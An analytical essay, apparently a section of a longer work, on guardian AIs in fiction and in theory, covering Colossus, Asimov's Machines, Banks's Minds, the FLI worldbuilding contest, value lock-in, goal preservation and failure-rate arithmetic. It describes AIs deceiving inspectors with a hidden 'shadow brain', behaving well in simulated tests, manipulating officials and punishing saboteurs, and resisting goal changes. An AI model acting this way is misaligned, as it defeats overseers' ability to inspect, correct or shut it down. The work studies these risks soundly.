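The American government makes much the same choice in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). The government gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals the machine inside a mountain, where no enemy can tamper with it. Colossus quickly detects a similar Soviet system, called Guardian, and demands a link to it. In the film, the two governments cut the link in alarm, and both machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. One missile gets through and destroys a Soviet town.

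Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, sees early on that he has lost control of it. Technicians secretly try to disarm the missiles during maintenance, but Colossus detects the sabotage and detonates two warheads in their silos. Its reasoning is cold but hard to fault on the facts. It has orders to prevent war, and it takes charge of people because they start wars.

The story is also a warning about relying on a second guardian for protection. Two rival states built Colossus and Guardian separately, but the machines merge rather than restrain each other, because they have more in common with each other than with the governments that built them. In the sequel novels, people bring Colossus down with help from Mars, then discover that they have disabled their best defence against the Martians.

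### Errors that turn out to be deliberate

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), is about how anyone could tell that a guardian had made a mistake. Computers called the Machines direct the economies of the world's four regions. Like all Asimov's robots, they obey the First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Then World Steel produces too much steel, the Mexican Canal falls two months behind and a Spanish mercury mine loses output. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, visits the regions to find out what is causing these small problems.

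The official in charge of the Tropics isn't worried. He jokes about a labour shortage in Mexico that arose because there were too few women nearby, and nobody had thought to give the Machine any data about sex. This is the one plain factual error in the story. The official in the North is sure that nobody can feed a Machine false data, because it rejects any figure that conflicts with the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. Byerley decides that the culprits must be members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and that they are disobeying instructions in order to discredit the Machines. He plans to outlaw the society.

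Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, explains that the Machines' errors are deliberate. Each Machine learns how far each executive tends to disobey and adjusts its instructions so that the disobedience produces the right result. The Machines now read the First Law as a duty to humanity as a whole. Because they believe that humanity would suffer without them, they are quietly moving their opponents into jobs where those people can do no harm.

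One of these opponents is Villafranca, an engineer on the canal. After a cave-in, he swore that the Machine had originally given him a different answer. Everybody assumed he was excusing his own mistake, and he lost his job, but if Calvin is right, he was telling the truth.

Calvin's theory would fit almost any evidence. When Byerley objects that she is guessing, she agrees, but says her guess is based on a lifetime's experience. He had asked a Machine about the errors, and it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." She takes this refusal as support for her view, but a Machine that had really broken down might also have caused a canal to be finished late and been unable to explain why. If people believe that every apparent error has a hidden purpose, they will dismiss the best evidence of a real one.

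The story also contains value drift. Nobody chose the Machines' new reading of the First Law, which allows them to harm an individual slightly for the sake of everyone else. Byerley finds this horrible, while Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. She expects the Machines to defeat any attempt to stop them.

### Banks's fallible Minds

The main exception among these writers is Iain M. Banks, whose novels about the Culture describe a rich and easygoing interstellar society. Its most powerful members, the Minds, are AIs far more intelligent than people, and they run its ships and habitats. The Culture also interferes in less fortunate societies, usually in secret and for their own good.

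In *Look to Windward* (2000), one of these interventions has caused a civil war that killed billions. The Culture had manipulated the politics of the Chelgrians, a species with a harsh caste system, in the hope of ending that system. The Minds had good intentions and immense powers of prediction, but they still misjudged what would happen. The Culture admits its responsibility, but a group of Chelgrians sends a bereaved soldier, Quilan, to take revenge by destroying the Mind that runs a Culture habitat. That Mind remembers people it killed in an earlier war.

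In *Excession* (1996), a mysterious object appears in space, and a small faction of the Culture's Minds uses it to tempt the Affront, a species that delights in cruelty, into starting a war that the Culture is bound to win. The conspirators think the Affront deserve it. Other Minds grow suspicious and uncover the plot, but too late to prevent the war from starting.

The Minds can catch one another's mistakes because there are a great many of them and none is in charge. The Culture can also survive its mistakes, because it is spread across so much of the galaxy that even an intervention disastrous for its victims does not threaten it. A guardian with one planet to look after might not get the chance to learn from an error on that scale.

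| Work | Does the guardian err? | Who notices? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) | Perhaps, when Gort kills two guards | Nobody treats it as an error | No |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Bad aim, with few factual errors | Its inventor and a salesman | No; the attack on the central brain fails |
| *Colossus* (1966; film 1970) | Bad aim, with sound reasoning | Its designer | Not in the original story |
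| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | One small factual error; the rest are apparently deliberate | Byerley, who misreads them | No, in Calvin's view |
| *Look to Windward* (2000) | Yes, a disastrous forecast | The Culture, which admits it | No, and it provokes revenge |
| *Excession* (1996) | Some Minds conspire to start a war | Other Minds | In part; they expose the plot after war begins |

### What researchers have counted

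Nobody seems to have counted how often fictional guardians make mistakes. The best-known survey of stories about AI covers a different question. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, examined 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted their main themes into four pairs. Each pair joins a hope to a fear:

- much longer lives, and the loss of one's identity;
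- freedom from work, and becoming redundant;
- having one's desires fulfilled by AI, and people no longer needing one another;
- power over others, and an AI uprising.

None of the four fears covers a loyal AI making an honest mistake. "Uprising" comes nearest, but a guardian that bombs the wrong laboratory by mistake is not rebelling. The figure of 300 therefore can't be used as the total when calculating how often guardians err.

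The Royal Society's report on AI narratives draws on discussions at four workshops held in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. It therefore offers informed opinion about common themes rather than a count of how often they appear.

The six works discussed here were chosen because they are famous and suit the question, and Banks is included because his Minds go wrong. A percentage drawn from them therefore wouldn't show how often guardians in fiction make mistakes.

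A proper count would also need rules for difficult cases. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" make almost no factual errors, but their entire rule is a mistake if judged by what people actually wanted. The 2022 worldbuilding contest might be a good place to start, since it drew 144 teams, according to the Future of Life Institute, and required each to explain how its world had kept AI safe.

### Why the hopeful depictions contain so few mistakes

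Guardians in hopeful fiction mostly succeed, probably in part because readers classify a story as a warning if its guardian fails badly. In *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (Future of Life Institute, 2022), a podcast interview with two of the organisers, Aguirre remarks that fictional dystopias mostly come from attempts at utopia that go wrong. The humanoids even hand out a hopeful depiction of themselves, a glossy brochure in which a woman leaves her typewriter for the beach while a robot does the typing.

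This selection effect explains the absence of disasters much better than the absence of small mistakes. The Aegis could wrongly banish a patient, apologise and bring her home, and its world would still be hopeful. Many readers regard the Culture as a utopia despite the Chelgrian war.

Classification seems to be only part of the explanation for the missing factual errors. Some do appear among the warnings. In the film *RoboCop* (1987), a prototype police robot called ED-209 orders an executive to drop his gun, fails to register that he has dropped it, and shoots him dead. But the humanoids and Colossus, which hold far more power than ED-209, are frightening because they are so competent. Storytellers seem to find a machine's motives more interesting than its errors of perception.

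The contest organisers wanted worlds that were "aspirational" as well as plausible, and their rules excluded major wars and global catastrophes. An entry therefore could not show a guardian starting a major war by mistake. Because every entrant had to depict peace, the peace in these entries is no evidence that their designs would maintain it.

The rules left little space for explanation either. The Future of Life Institute's announcement set 14 questions and limited each answer to fewer than 250 words, except one on national decision-making, which could run to 500. It is hard to describe a world's entire AI safety system in 250 words and also explain how its decisions could be appealed.

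The brevity is only a partial excuse, though. Entrants also wrote two short stories of up to 1,000 words each and a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events for every year, where a wrongful raid would have taken up one line. They also had clear openings to report bad news, since some of the questions asked which human rights had become less well respected and how AI had stayed under control "at least so far".

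The contest brief does more to explain why the entries don't mention value drift. Every timeline ended in 2045, when human-level AI might be only five years old, so no entry had to show a guardian staying reliable for centuries. But Goertzel's AI Nanny, Consensus-1 and the Aegis did not come from the contest, so their creators were free to show them making mistakes.

Some authors may also leave risks out on purpose. One finalist, entrant 281, published an appendix about dangers he had noticed but considered irresponsible to discuss in work meant for the general public. In a comment on fellow finalist Jackson Wagner's guide to the entries, he recommended the appendix to readers who wanted to see his proposals "in brighter and harsher light".

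In his world, researchers learn to read an AI's internal beliefs and ask it what would happen if they released it, for instance whether anything like a human being would still exist in a hundred years. A frightening answer would persuade governments to stop racing and work together. In the appendix, he explains how an AI that expected an inspection could defeat this. It might build a large "mask brain" that sincerely believed itself to be friendly, while a small hidden "shadow brain" kept the original goal and waited. He admits that he does not know how to prevent this. He had accidentally implied in his original entry that the questioning reliably tested an AI's goals, and the organisers let him correct it.

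Such restraint can be deliberate. The institute warned in its announcement that vivid pictures of disaster, such as those in dystopian films, can make people respond to the possibility of a bad outcome and ignore its probability. A writer who shared that concern might reasonably put the worst risks in an appendix.

The risk that entrant 281 left out of his entry was mainly that an AI would deceive its inspectors before its release. He did include mistaken interventions, with misfiring drone interceptors killing 593 birds. In the appendix, he calls this figure partly a joke, since he would not expect more than ten such accidents. But he adds that any system good enough to stop assassination by drone could probably kill far more birds than that. He also concedes that his arrest robots did not need winches, which were a strangulation risk.

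A more serious case gets less attention. He wonders whether society should reserve the power to disempower people who truly love to cause suffering. He isn't sure such people exist, and notes that they would hide their nature if they did. A guardian ordered to find people who hide their nature would surely condemn some others by mistake, but he does not pursue this point.

His appendix is direct evidence of restraint, though from only one author. It also shows that a hopeful entry could include enforcement errors when its author thought of them, and perhaps most of the other writers didn't.

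### Whether a hopeful picture needs to include the risks

A hopeful writer can fairly reply that describing a goal doesn't require assessing its risks. Aguirre makes a good case for this in the interview. He argues that parents should imagine what might happen to their children, but that those who imagine only disasters will overlook opportunities. A society likewise needs some idea of what it wants, even though the future won't turn out as planned. His colleague Yelizarova adds that hopeful futures are harder to imagine than bad ones, because a detailed hopeful future needs answers to some of today's most pressing problems.

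The builder does have to include one, though, and the institute hoped that people would build on some of these sketches. It called the entries "detailed roadmaps", though it also stated that worldbuilding is not prediction. In its announcement, the institute said that answers about how a world had kept AI safe might suggest policies for it to investigate and perhaps advocate, and that several of its existing policy initiatives had begun at a 2019 worldbuilding event. Anyone who takes a policy from a depiction needs to know what happens when the policy goes wrong. Influence can also be less direct. Cave and Dihal argue that ideas about AI can affect how people develop and regulate it, even when those ideas have little to do with the real technology.

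The defence also fails when the guardian is the means of reaching the goal. A world without war or disease is a reasonable goal to depict. But an AI that polices every laboratory is a proposed way of getting there, and whether it would work depends partly on its error rate. One way to test a depiction is to add a single wrongful raid and see what follows. Leaving the raid out does no harm if the victims can appeal and the owners can correct the guardian, but it hides a serious design flaw if the guardian would treat the victims' protest as a new threat.

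A writer who uses the picture to argue that a guardian would be better than human government can't use the defence either. Everyone knows about wrongful arrests, corrupt officials and failed treaties, so the comparison already includes human government's mistakes. To be fair, it would have to include the guardian's mistakes as well.

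## The theory of keeping an AI's values fixed for centuries

The hopeful scenarios mostly assume that a guardian's aims will last. The most careful argument that they could last, which is also partly a warning, is in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). The paper argues that once AGI exists, people could build an institution of AI systems that would faithfully pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Its examples include permanent democracy, a permanent ban on certain weapons of mass destruction and permanent reverence for one particular religion.

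They claim only that this is feasible, and largely set aside whether anyone would do it. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. In the most ambitious version, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Such an institution would be close to a guardian AI, so their argument is directly relevant to the assumption that a guardian's values would stay stable.

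### Storing what the makers meant

The makers first need a record of their values, and writing is a poor one. The Bible has outlasted its writers by thousands of years, but nobody can ask them about a technology they never saw, and they did not write down enough for anyone to work out what they would have said.

Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing values in minds that can answer questions. One option is whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. Another is a newly designed AI that spends a long time with the founders, learning how they would apply their principles to many awkward cases. If Goertzel's Nanny were unsure what "scarcity" meant in a changed world, it could describe that world to a stored mind that knew what the designers had intended.

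A guardian made of emulated people might split into factions, even if they were all copies of the same person. Much of what people want concerns themselves, so each copy would care about its own happiness, and two copies could come into conflict. Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AI to arrive sooner than emulations and to give its makers more control over its goals.

### Keeping the record intact

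Computer memory occasionally changes a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, for example when a cosmic ray hits it. The remedy is to store several copies, compare them regularly and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority.

Suppose that each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any given day, a rate taken from an estimate that Finnveden and colleagues link to in their paper. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) contains 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so a single copy would pick up about 120,000 errors on the first day.

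Suppose every bit is stored five times, and all five copies are reset to the majority value once a day. A bit is then recorded wrongly only if at least three of its copies flip on the same day. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance of this is about 10*p*³, or 3.4 × 10⁻³² per bit per day, where *p* is the chance that a single copy flips in a day. Multiplying by the number of bits in a petabyte and by the 3.65 × 10¹¹ days in a billion years gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that even one bit in the whole record is wrong after that time.

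| Copies of each bit | Daily repair | Expected wrong bits after 1,000 years | Expected wrong bits after a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 44 billion | About half of them, so nothing is left |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 2 million |
| 5 | No | 13 | About half of them, so nothing is left |
| 5 | Yes | 0.0000000001 | 0.0001 |

The repairs matter as much as the copies. Without repairs, each bit would flip more than five times on average over a billion years, so the five copies would be effectively random and a vote among them would be useless.

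Earthquakes and careless technicians can destroy a whole site at once, so the estimate also assumes the data is stored at five sites. If each site has a 0.1 percent chance of being lost on any day, and the institution replaces a lost site within a day, the probability of losing all five together is 10⁻¹⁵ per day. The chance of this happening in a billion years is about 0.04 percent. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the storage of a single copy.

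A reader of the paper asked whether a civilisation that devoted 24/25 of its storage to backups would be too weak to compete with its rivals. Finnveden replied that it would need this much backup only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. He added that even a civilisation that didn't care about value drift would want to prevent random errors, because they might damage it much as cancer damages a body, by splitting it into squabbling factions that a united enemy could conquer.

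Computers can protect their calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer. For a calculation of *w* steps, the total work grows as *w* log *w*, which is manageable even for very large calculations.

This assumes the errors are independent. Five copies give no protection against a common-cause failure, such as a bug in the daily repair program. An attacker who controlled that program could overwrite all the copies with the same wrong value, and the next day's vote would not detect the change. Still, accidental damage to a guardian's stored values over a few centuries looks like a problem engineers could solve.

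### How an AI's goals might drift

People's values change when they go hungry, as they age, when others press them to conform, and when they meet a new fact or argument. Finnveden and colleagues think evolution probably gave us these tendencies because they helped our ancestors. Developers who understood how training shapes an AI's goals could remove many of them. AI systems also need not age or die, so the institution would never have to worry about what its next leader believes. (How much this matters is unclear. They mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.)

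They also argue that the makers of such an institution have an easier alignment problem than most AI developers. Human-level AI would be enough. The institution could ban competing AI systems, so its makers could study their own for as long as they liked. The AI's values also need not match theirs exactly. For example, a system that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction can misjudge unusual cases, as long as it stops every flagrant use and rarely interferes with normal life.

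The guardians in the hopeful scenarios have to contain the most capable AI in the world, and that is hard to reconcile with human-level ability. An institution of human-level AIs could probably meet that requirement only by forbidding more capable AIs everywhere, for as long as the institution lasted.

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its program correctly, but it doesn't prevent an AI from changing its values as a result of running that program correctly. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge this limit, which is the main weakness in the case for stable values.

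How serious drift is depends on how the AI holds its goals. If they are stored in a separate file that learning doesn't change, the five copies and the daily vote mostly solve the problem. When a reader made this point, Finnveden agreed that most of the paper's section on drift would then be irrelevant. He had mostly been imagining an AI whose values are spread through the same heuristics and habits of thought it uses for everything else, as a person's seem to be. In such an AI, learning a fact about the world might also shift a value.

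A separate file would still have to refer to things in the world. "Protect human beings" depends on the AI's concept of a human being, which it may revise for good reasons, such as meeting people who have merged with machines. Researchers call it an ontological crisis when an agent's picture of the world changes so much that its goals no longer clearly refer to anything.

### Copies that supervise copies

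Finnveden and colleagues can't rule out drift in a single AI, so they describe an institution that could keep its values even if some of its members drifted. Suppose an AI that has spent thirty years inspecting biology laboratories wants to destroy one. The institution starts a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no time to drift, and tells the copy only what it needs to know to judge the case. Because the briefing might be slanted, the institution starts several such copies, briefs them differently, lets some advise on how to brief the others, and has them all discuss the decision.

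Most jobs need less care. An AI whose work requires little memory can periodically return to a well-tested state. The inspector would lose thirty years of useful experience that way, so copies with less experience supervise it instead. They may not understand everything it does, but they could stop it from doing anything catastrophic. If drift is effectively random, the institution can ask many AIs with slightly different histories the same question and follow the majority.

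The vote works for the same reason as the five copies of a bit, and has the same limit. If one persuasive but mistaken argument sways most of the AIs, the majority will be wrong. Fresh copies have an advantage because they haven't heard the argument. But somebody has to explain the case to them, and that explanation may have to include the argument.

The institution also needs to check whether an AI is still loyal. Its testers can place the AI in simulated crises and see how it behaves. A disloyal AI might recognise a simulation and behave well during it, but if the testers are at least as clever as the AI, they can find and remove whatever gives the simulation away.

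Some situations are impossible to simulate. For example, multiplying two huge prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible. Anyone can still check a proposed answer quickly. An AI could therefore behave perfectly until someone showed it the factors of a particular number, and testers who didn't know those factors could never trigger the bad behaviour. The paper's first solution is to supervise an AI whenever it encounters something that nobody could have tested.

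The second method is to interpret the AI's calculations, all of which its supervisors can already see. If they could understand them, they could look directly for disloyal intentions, or make the AI believe that nobody was testing it. They might even detect a change in its goals without learning which argument had caused it, so that the argument could not corrupt them too. The makers of Core Central hoped intent analysis would do much the same. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution willing to spend heavily on transparency could eventually make an AI highly transparent, which is fairly modest confidence in a method that may have to work for centuries.

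### Learning new things without changing

One reader described a case that these checks might miss. A civilisation has locked in the aim of creating as much pleasure as possible, and produces a material designed to experience it. One of its AIs discovers an argument for a new design that would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but a reasoning flaw widespread among the civilisation's AIs leads them to accept it and adopt the new design. They then produce something their founders never wanted, although the founders' values are still stored intact. Replacing the AIs with fresh copies would not help if the copies had the same flaw.

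Finnveden replied that a civilisation could avoid this by being "unreasonably conservative", though he thought this seemed a bad idea. Most of its AIs would stick narrowly to their jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. The reader doubted that anyone could stop philosophy while letting technology advance, since new technologies raise philosophical questions, including how to use them safely. The reader also thought that whether lock-in was feasible mattered less than how much value it would sacrifice, since the only way to fix a civilisation's values might throw away 99 percent of what the universe could be worth.

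The conservative option is a particular problem for a guardian, because its job is to recognise new dangers. A guardian that stopped learning in 1900 would have known to watch for dynamite but not uranium. To recognise a danger its makers had never heard of, a guardian has to form new concepts and decide how its old instructions apply to them, and each such decision could cause its values to drift.

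A guardian could escape this dilemma by stopping the world from changing as well. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. They think a civilisation willing to give up economic growth and technological progress could quite easily avoid changes in its values. They are less sure about AI systems that keep learning. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but say they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

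Stagnation would defeat the purpose of a guardian like Goertzel's Nanny, which he wanted only to buy time.

### An agent's reasons to protect its goals

A guardian that allows progress will eventually have to upgrade itself or be replaced by a more capable successor. Either way, each version has to make sure that the next one shares its values. Omohundro, whose argument about power-seeking Goertzel tried to answer, says that each version at least has a motive to do so (*AGI-08 Talk*, conference talk transcript, 2009).

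If an arsonist managed to give an AI that loves books the goal of burning them, the AI would spend its future destroying what it now values. Judged by its present goal, this is about the worst thing that could happen, so the AI has a strong reason to prevent the change. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, including a guardian's. If this reasoning is right, a guardian would defend its values without being ordered to.

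The drive to protect goals comes with a drive to clarify them. Developers may bury an AI's goals in a complicated program, and Omohundro expects the AI to spell them out so that its future versions preserve them. He also expects it to remove inconsistencies. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who will therefore travel in circles forever. But spelling out a vague goal means choosing among several possible meanings. The AI may choose one that its makers would have rejected, and it would then have as much reason to protect that meaning as it would the right one.

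He allows three exceptions, two of which he considers unlikely to matter. An agent might have a strange goal that refers to its own stored goals, or might delete part of a very large set of goals to save space. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, could well matter to a guardian. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its enemies, so that they believe it will retaliate even if doing so badly harms it. A guardian has enemies by the nature of its work. It might decide to become vengeful as the best way to deter them, and it could remain vengeful long after they had gone.

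The talk also casts doubt on part of Goertzel's design, the strong inhibition against rapid changes to the Nanny's own intelligence. Omohundro considers giving an AI a kind of revulsion against altering itself, and predicts that it would look for a way around the revulsion, perhaps by building a second machine to do the forbidden thinking. This worry is weaker if the inhibition is one of the AI's goals, because the AI would then have no reason to get around it. But its makers would have to define "changing itself" broadly enough to include building the second machine.

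### The self-trust problem

An AI may want a trustworthy successor but be unable to recognise one. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a paper on "tiling agents", which can approve successors built on the same principles as themselves. Those successors can approve further successors in turn, like a pattern of tiles that repeats forever. They found an obstacle to this in mathematical logic.

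Suppose a guardian takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It designs a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The guardian can't check in advance every proof the successor will ever find, so it would have to prove in general that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Since both use the same axioms, the guardian would have to prove that its own axioms can be trusted.

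Löb's theorem, proved in 1955, makes this impossible for any reasonably powerful set of axioms that is free of contradictions. Under the theorem, axioms that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A guardian that could prove its general principle for every action could therefore prove that every action was safe, including the destruction of a city, and its proofs would be useless for telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

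The guardian could still approve a successor with weaker axioms, whose reliability it can prove from its own stronger ones. But that successor would have to choose one with even weaker axioms, and after enough generations the guardian could hardly reason at all.

The problem affects more than one design. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent uses them to reason about its own reasoning. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper also presents two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

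Another way around the problem is to let the second agent think but not act, which *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) treats as a much easier case. The same paper describes constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, without any of them falling below a set level of reasoning power. *Working through a small tiling result* attributes the failure to using one proof of limited length to guarantee all future proofs of any length, and suggests that an agent should instead check each successor in turn.

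These advances concern idealised agents. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems agents face as parts of the world they reason about, distinguishes the task of trusting one's future self from that of building a more intelligent successor. A guardian would face the second task, which is harder. An agent may also not fully understand its own goals, and so not know exactly what it should pass on.

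Löb's theorem applies to an agent that insists on proof. It doesn't predict that a guardian's successors will go wrong. A real guardian could rely on testing and experience, as people do when they appoint a judge or a surgeon. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new AI only slightly stronger than the last and having several of the older ones, with more computing power, check each of its decisions. They describe this as a hope, and it seems a sensible one. But this sort of evidence leaves some chance of error at every handover, and there may be many handovers over centuries.

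Present-day AI systems are very different from the agents in the theorems. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have established conditions under which an idealised agent preserves its goals, but that experiments have found that the alignment of AI systems can shift over even a limited series of updates. We don't yet know what happens to language-model systems over a long series. The survey adds that a system that can revise how it improves itself may relax its own safety checks, so a guarantee about one version has to be checked again for the next.

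### A guarantee that passes itself on

Succession also matters to governments that want to bind themselves. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could build AI systems that refuse to help with such a threat, no matter who asks. But AI systems increasingly help build their successors, and a system that refuses might still help build one that doesn't.

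Their possible solution is to make the guarantee cover succession, so that system *n* refuses to help create system *n* + 1 unless the new system has the guarantee too. If this works at every step, the guarantee lasts as long as AI systems build their successors.

Patell and Guest expect keeping an AI's values fixed for centuries to be extremely difficult. Developers can't yet make a single AI system refuse reliably, and making the refusal persist through many generations is presumably harder. Rivals would also have to confirm that no secret data centre was training a system without the guarantee, and that nobody had trained the guarantee out of a known system. Anyone with the system's weights can remove it cheaply.

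The scheme has an obvious gap, since people could build system *n* + 1 without any help from system *n*. The paper returns to this when it discusses penalties that would automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first. Any attempt to build AI systems outside the arrangement could also trigger these penalties. But if there were no way to halt them, a false alarm could lead to disastrous damage.

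A guardian could close the gap more easily than the United States could, because it would already have the power to stop anyone from building a rival. The guarantee would be very hard to escape, which is reassuring only if its contents are right. Patell and Guest warn that the mechanism would deliberately suppress people's ability to change an AI's goals, an ability that many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. They also warn that someone could use the mechanism to lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

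### Stable values and right values

All of these methods preserve bad values as well as good ones. Suppose a guardian's makers carelessly define a threat to humanity in a way that includes any attempt to switch the guardian off. The five copies will preserve the careless definition, the fresh copies will apply it, and each version will require the next one to adopt it.

The loyalty checks could make this worse. Finnveden and colleagues would have supervisors look for warning signs in an AI's thoughts, such as doubt about the institution's original principles. An AI that had noticed the mistake in the definition would show this doubt, and the supervisors might well reset it.

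Values sometimes change for the better. If well-meaning Europeans had built a guardian in 1700 and its values had never drifted, it might still be returning escaped slaves to their owners. The makers of a guardian today presumably have moral blind spots too, and by definition they can't list them.

Formation Research, a group concerned with the risks of lock-in, accepts that AI systems could preserve values perfectly and treats this as the problem to solve. It points out that each new leader of North Korea has brought some variation despite the regime's efforts to stay the same, whereas an AI ruler would bring none. The group therefore proposes making such a ruler less reliable, for example by adding random noise to its weights while it runs, restarting it at regular intervals or designing it to wear out.

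The group concedes that noise would probably make the AI worse at everything, when the aim is to make it worse only at holding on to power. A guardian with random faults might also attack a vaccine laboratory. Restarting the AI is more promising, but Finnveden and his co-authors recommend resets for the opposite purpose of returning an AI to its original values. A restart weakens lock-in only if other people get a chance to intervene before the AI resumes control. The group also admits that a built-in restart would fail if the AI could redesign itself.

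A better compromise may be a guardian whose values can change, but only through a few channels that its makers endorse. Finnveden and colleagues mention democratic voting and moral reflection. They also describe how this could go wrong for an institution that wants to keep its power, obey the population, and avoid interfering with what people believe. If a new technology leads people to want the institution replaced, it can't do all three. A guardian in that position might give up its power, ignore the vote, or start managing public opinion, and its makers would need to decide in advance which it would do.

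The makers could begin by giving the institution enough stability to last a few decades, then add more as people became surer of their values. This would leave time to find and correct mistakes. But if the guardian became slightly harder to change each year, there might never be a clear moment when anyone decided that its values were good enough to keep.

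## The arithmetic of relying on one guardian

If careful design can reduce the risk of value drift but not rule it out, a guardian has some chance of failing each year, and small yearly chances add up over centuries. A few simple models show how small the yearly chance has to be for a guardian to stay reliable that long. Nobody has run a guardian AI, so nobody knows its failure rate. Every input below is illustrative unless it comes from a named source, and the results are useful mainly for finding which inputs matter most, not as forecasts.

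### Small yearly risks over centuries

Suppose a guardian fails at a constant rate *h* per year, where failing means that any of the four assumptions permanently breaks down. Its chance of lasting *t* years is exp(−*ht*), which shrinks by the same proportion every century.

| Yearly failure rate (illustrative) | Chance of lasting 200 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
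| 0.1% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99% |

Few governments have lasted a thousand years, so a failure rate of 0.1% a year would be very good by human standards. At that rate, the guardian would still have about a two in five chance of failing within 500 years. Goertzel's limit of 200 years lowers the risk, but the Nanny would still have nearly a one in five chance of failing.

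A 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years requires a total failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 a year. If the four assumptions contribute equally to that rate, each can fail only once in 400,000 years on average. Because their rates add up, the weakest assumption largely determines the result. A guardian that never drifted, split or made a mistake, but had a 0.1% chance each year of falling into the wrong hands, would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

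Nobody could confirm such a low rate by watching the guardian. After a system has run for *n* years without failing, an observer can be 95% confident only that its yearly failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 years without a failure. The guardian's makers could instead test 300,000 simulated copies for a year each, but that would reveal little about what happens to a guardian in its fifth century. Their confidence would have to come mostly from understanding the design.

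The failure rate need not stay constant. It might rise as drift accumulates, or fall if engineers find the worst faults early. If the rate started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the guardian would have an 82% chance of never failing. In the very long run, the guardian's survival therefore depends more on whether the rate falls than on its starting value.

### When a guardian is better than none

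A guardian could be far less than 99% reliable and still be worth having, because a world without one is dangerous too. Let *r* be the yearly risk of catastrophe without a guardian, and let *e* be the share of that risk the guardian removes. With the guardian, the yearly risk is the remaining (1 − *e*)*r* plus the guardian's own failure rate *h*. The guardian makes the world safer only if *h* is less than *e* times *r*.

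*High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper about the value of preventing human extinction, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) by 2100. Spread evenly, that is roughly 0.2% a year, which is one possible value for *r*. Ord's estimate is an informed guess rather than a measurement. If a guardian removed 90% of that risk, it would break even at a failure rate of 0.18% a year, or about 1 in 560.

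This test is much easier than the earlier one. A guardian with a 0.1% chance of failing each year would pass it, and would raise the chance of getting through 1,000 years from about 14% to 30%. That more than doubles humanity's chances, but it leaves about a 70% chance of disaster, which is not the safe future that the hopeful depictions promise.

The comparison changes if *r* would fall even without a guardian. Some writers believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous few centuries after which the risk drops to a low level. Suppose the risk is 0.2% a year for a century and 0.002% a year afterwards, and a guardian removes 90% of it but has a 0.1% chance of failing each year.

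| Arrangement (illustrative) | Chance of getting through 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| No guardian | 80% |
| A guardian for the first 100 years only | 87% |
| A guardian for all 1,000 years | 36% |

The guardian is helpful for a century and then becomes the greatest danger in the world. On these numbers, Goertzel's retirement date improves safety more than any improvement in the guardian's ability to spot threats. But somebody has to judge when the dangerous period is over, and the guardian may have the best information about that and the most power over the decision.

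*High risk, low reward* gives reasons to doubt that the risk will fall by itself, even if humanity grows wiser and more united. It points out that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting all countries would make everyone's safety at most twenty times as important to a government as its own citizens' safety is now. That increase is far too small to explain the enormous drop in risk that the theory needs.

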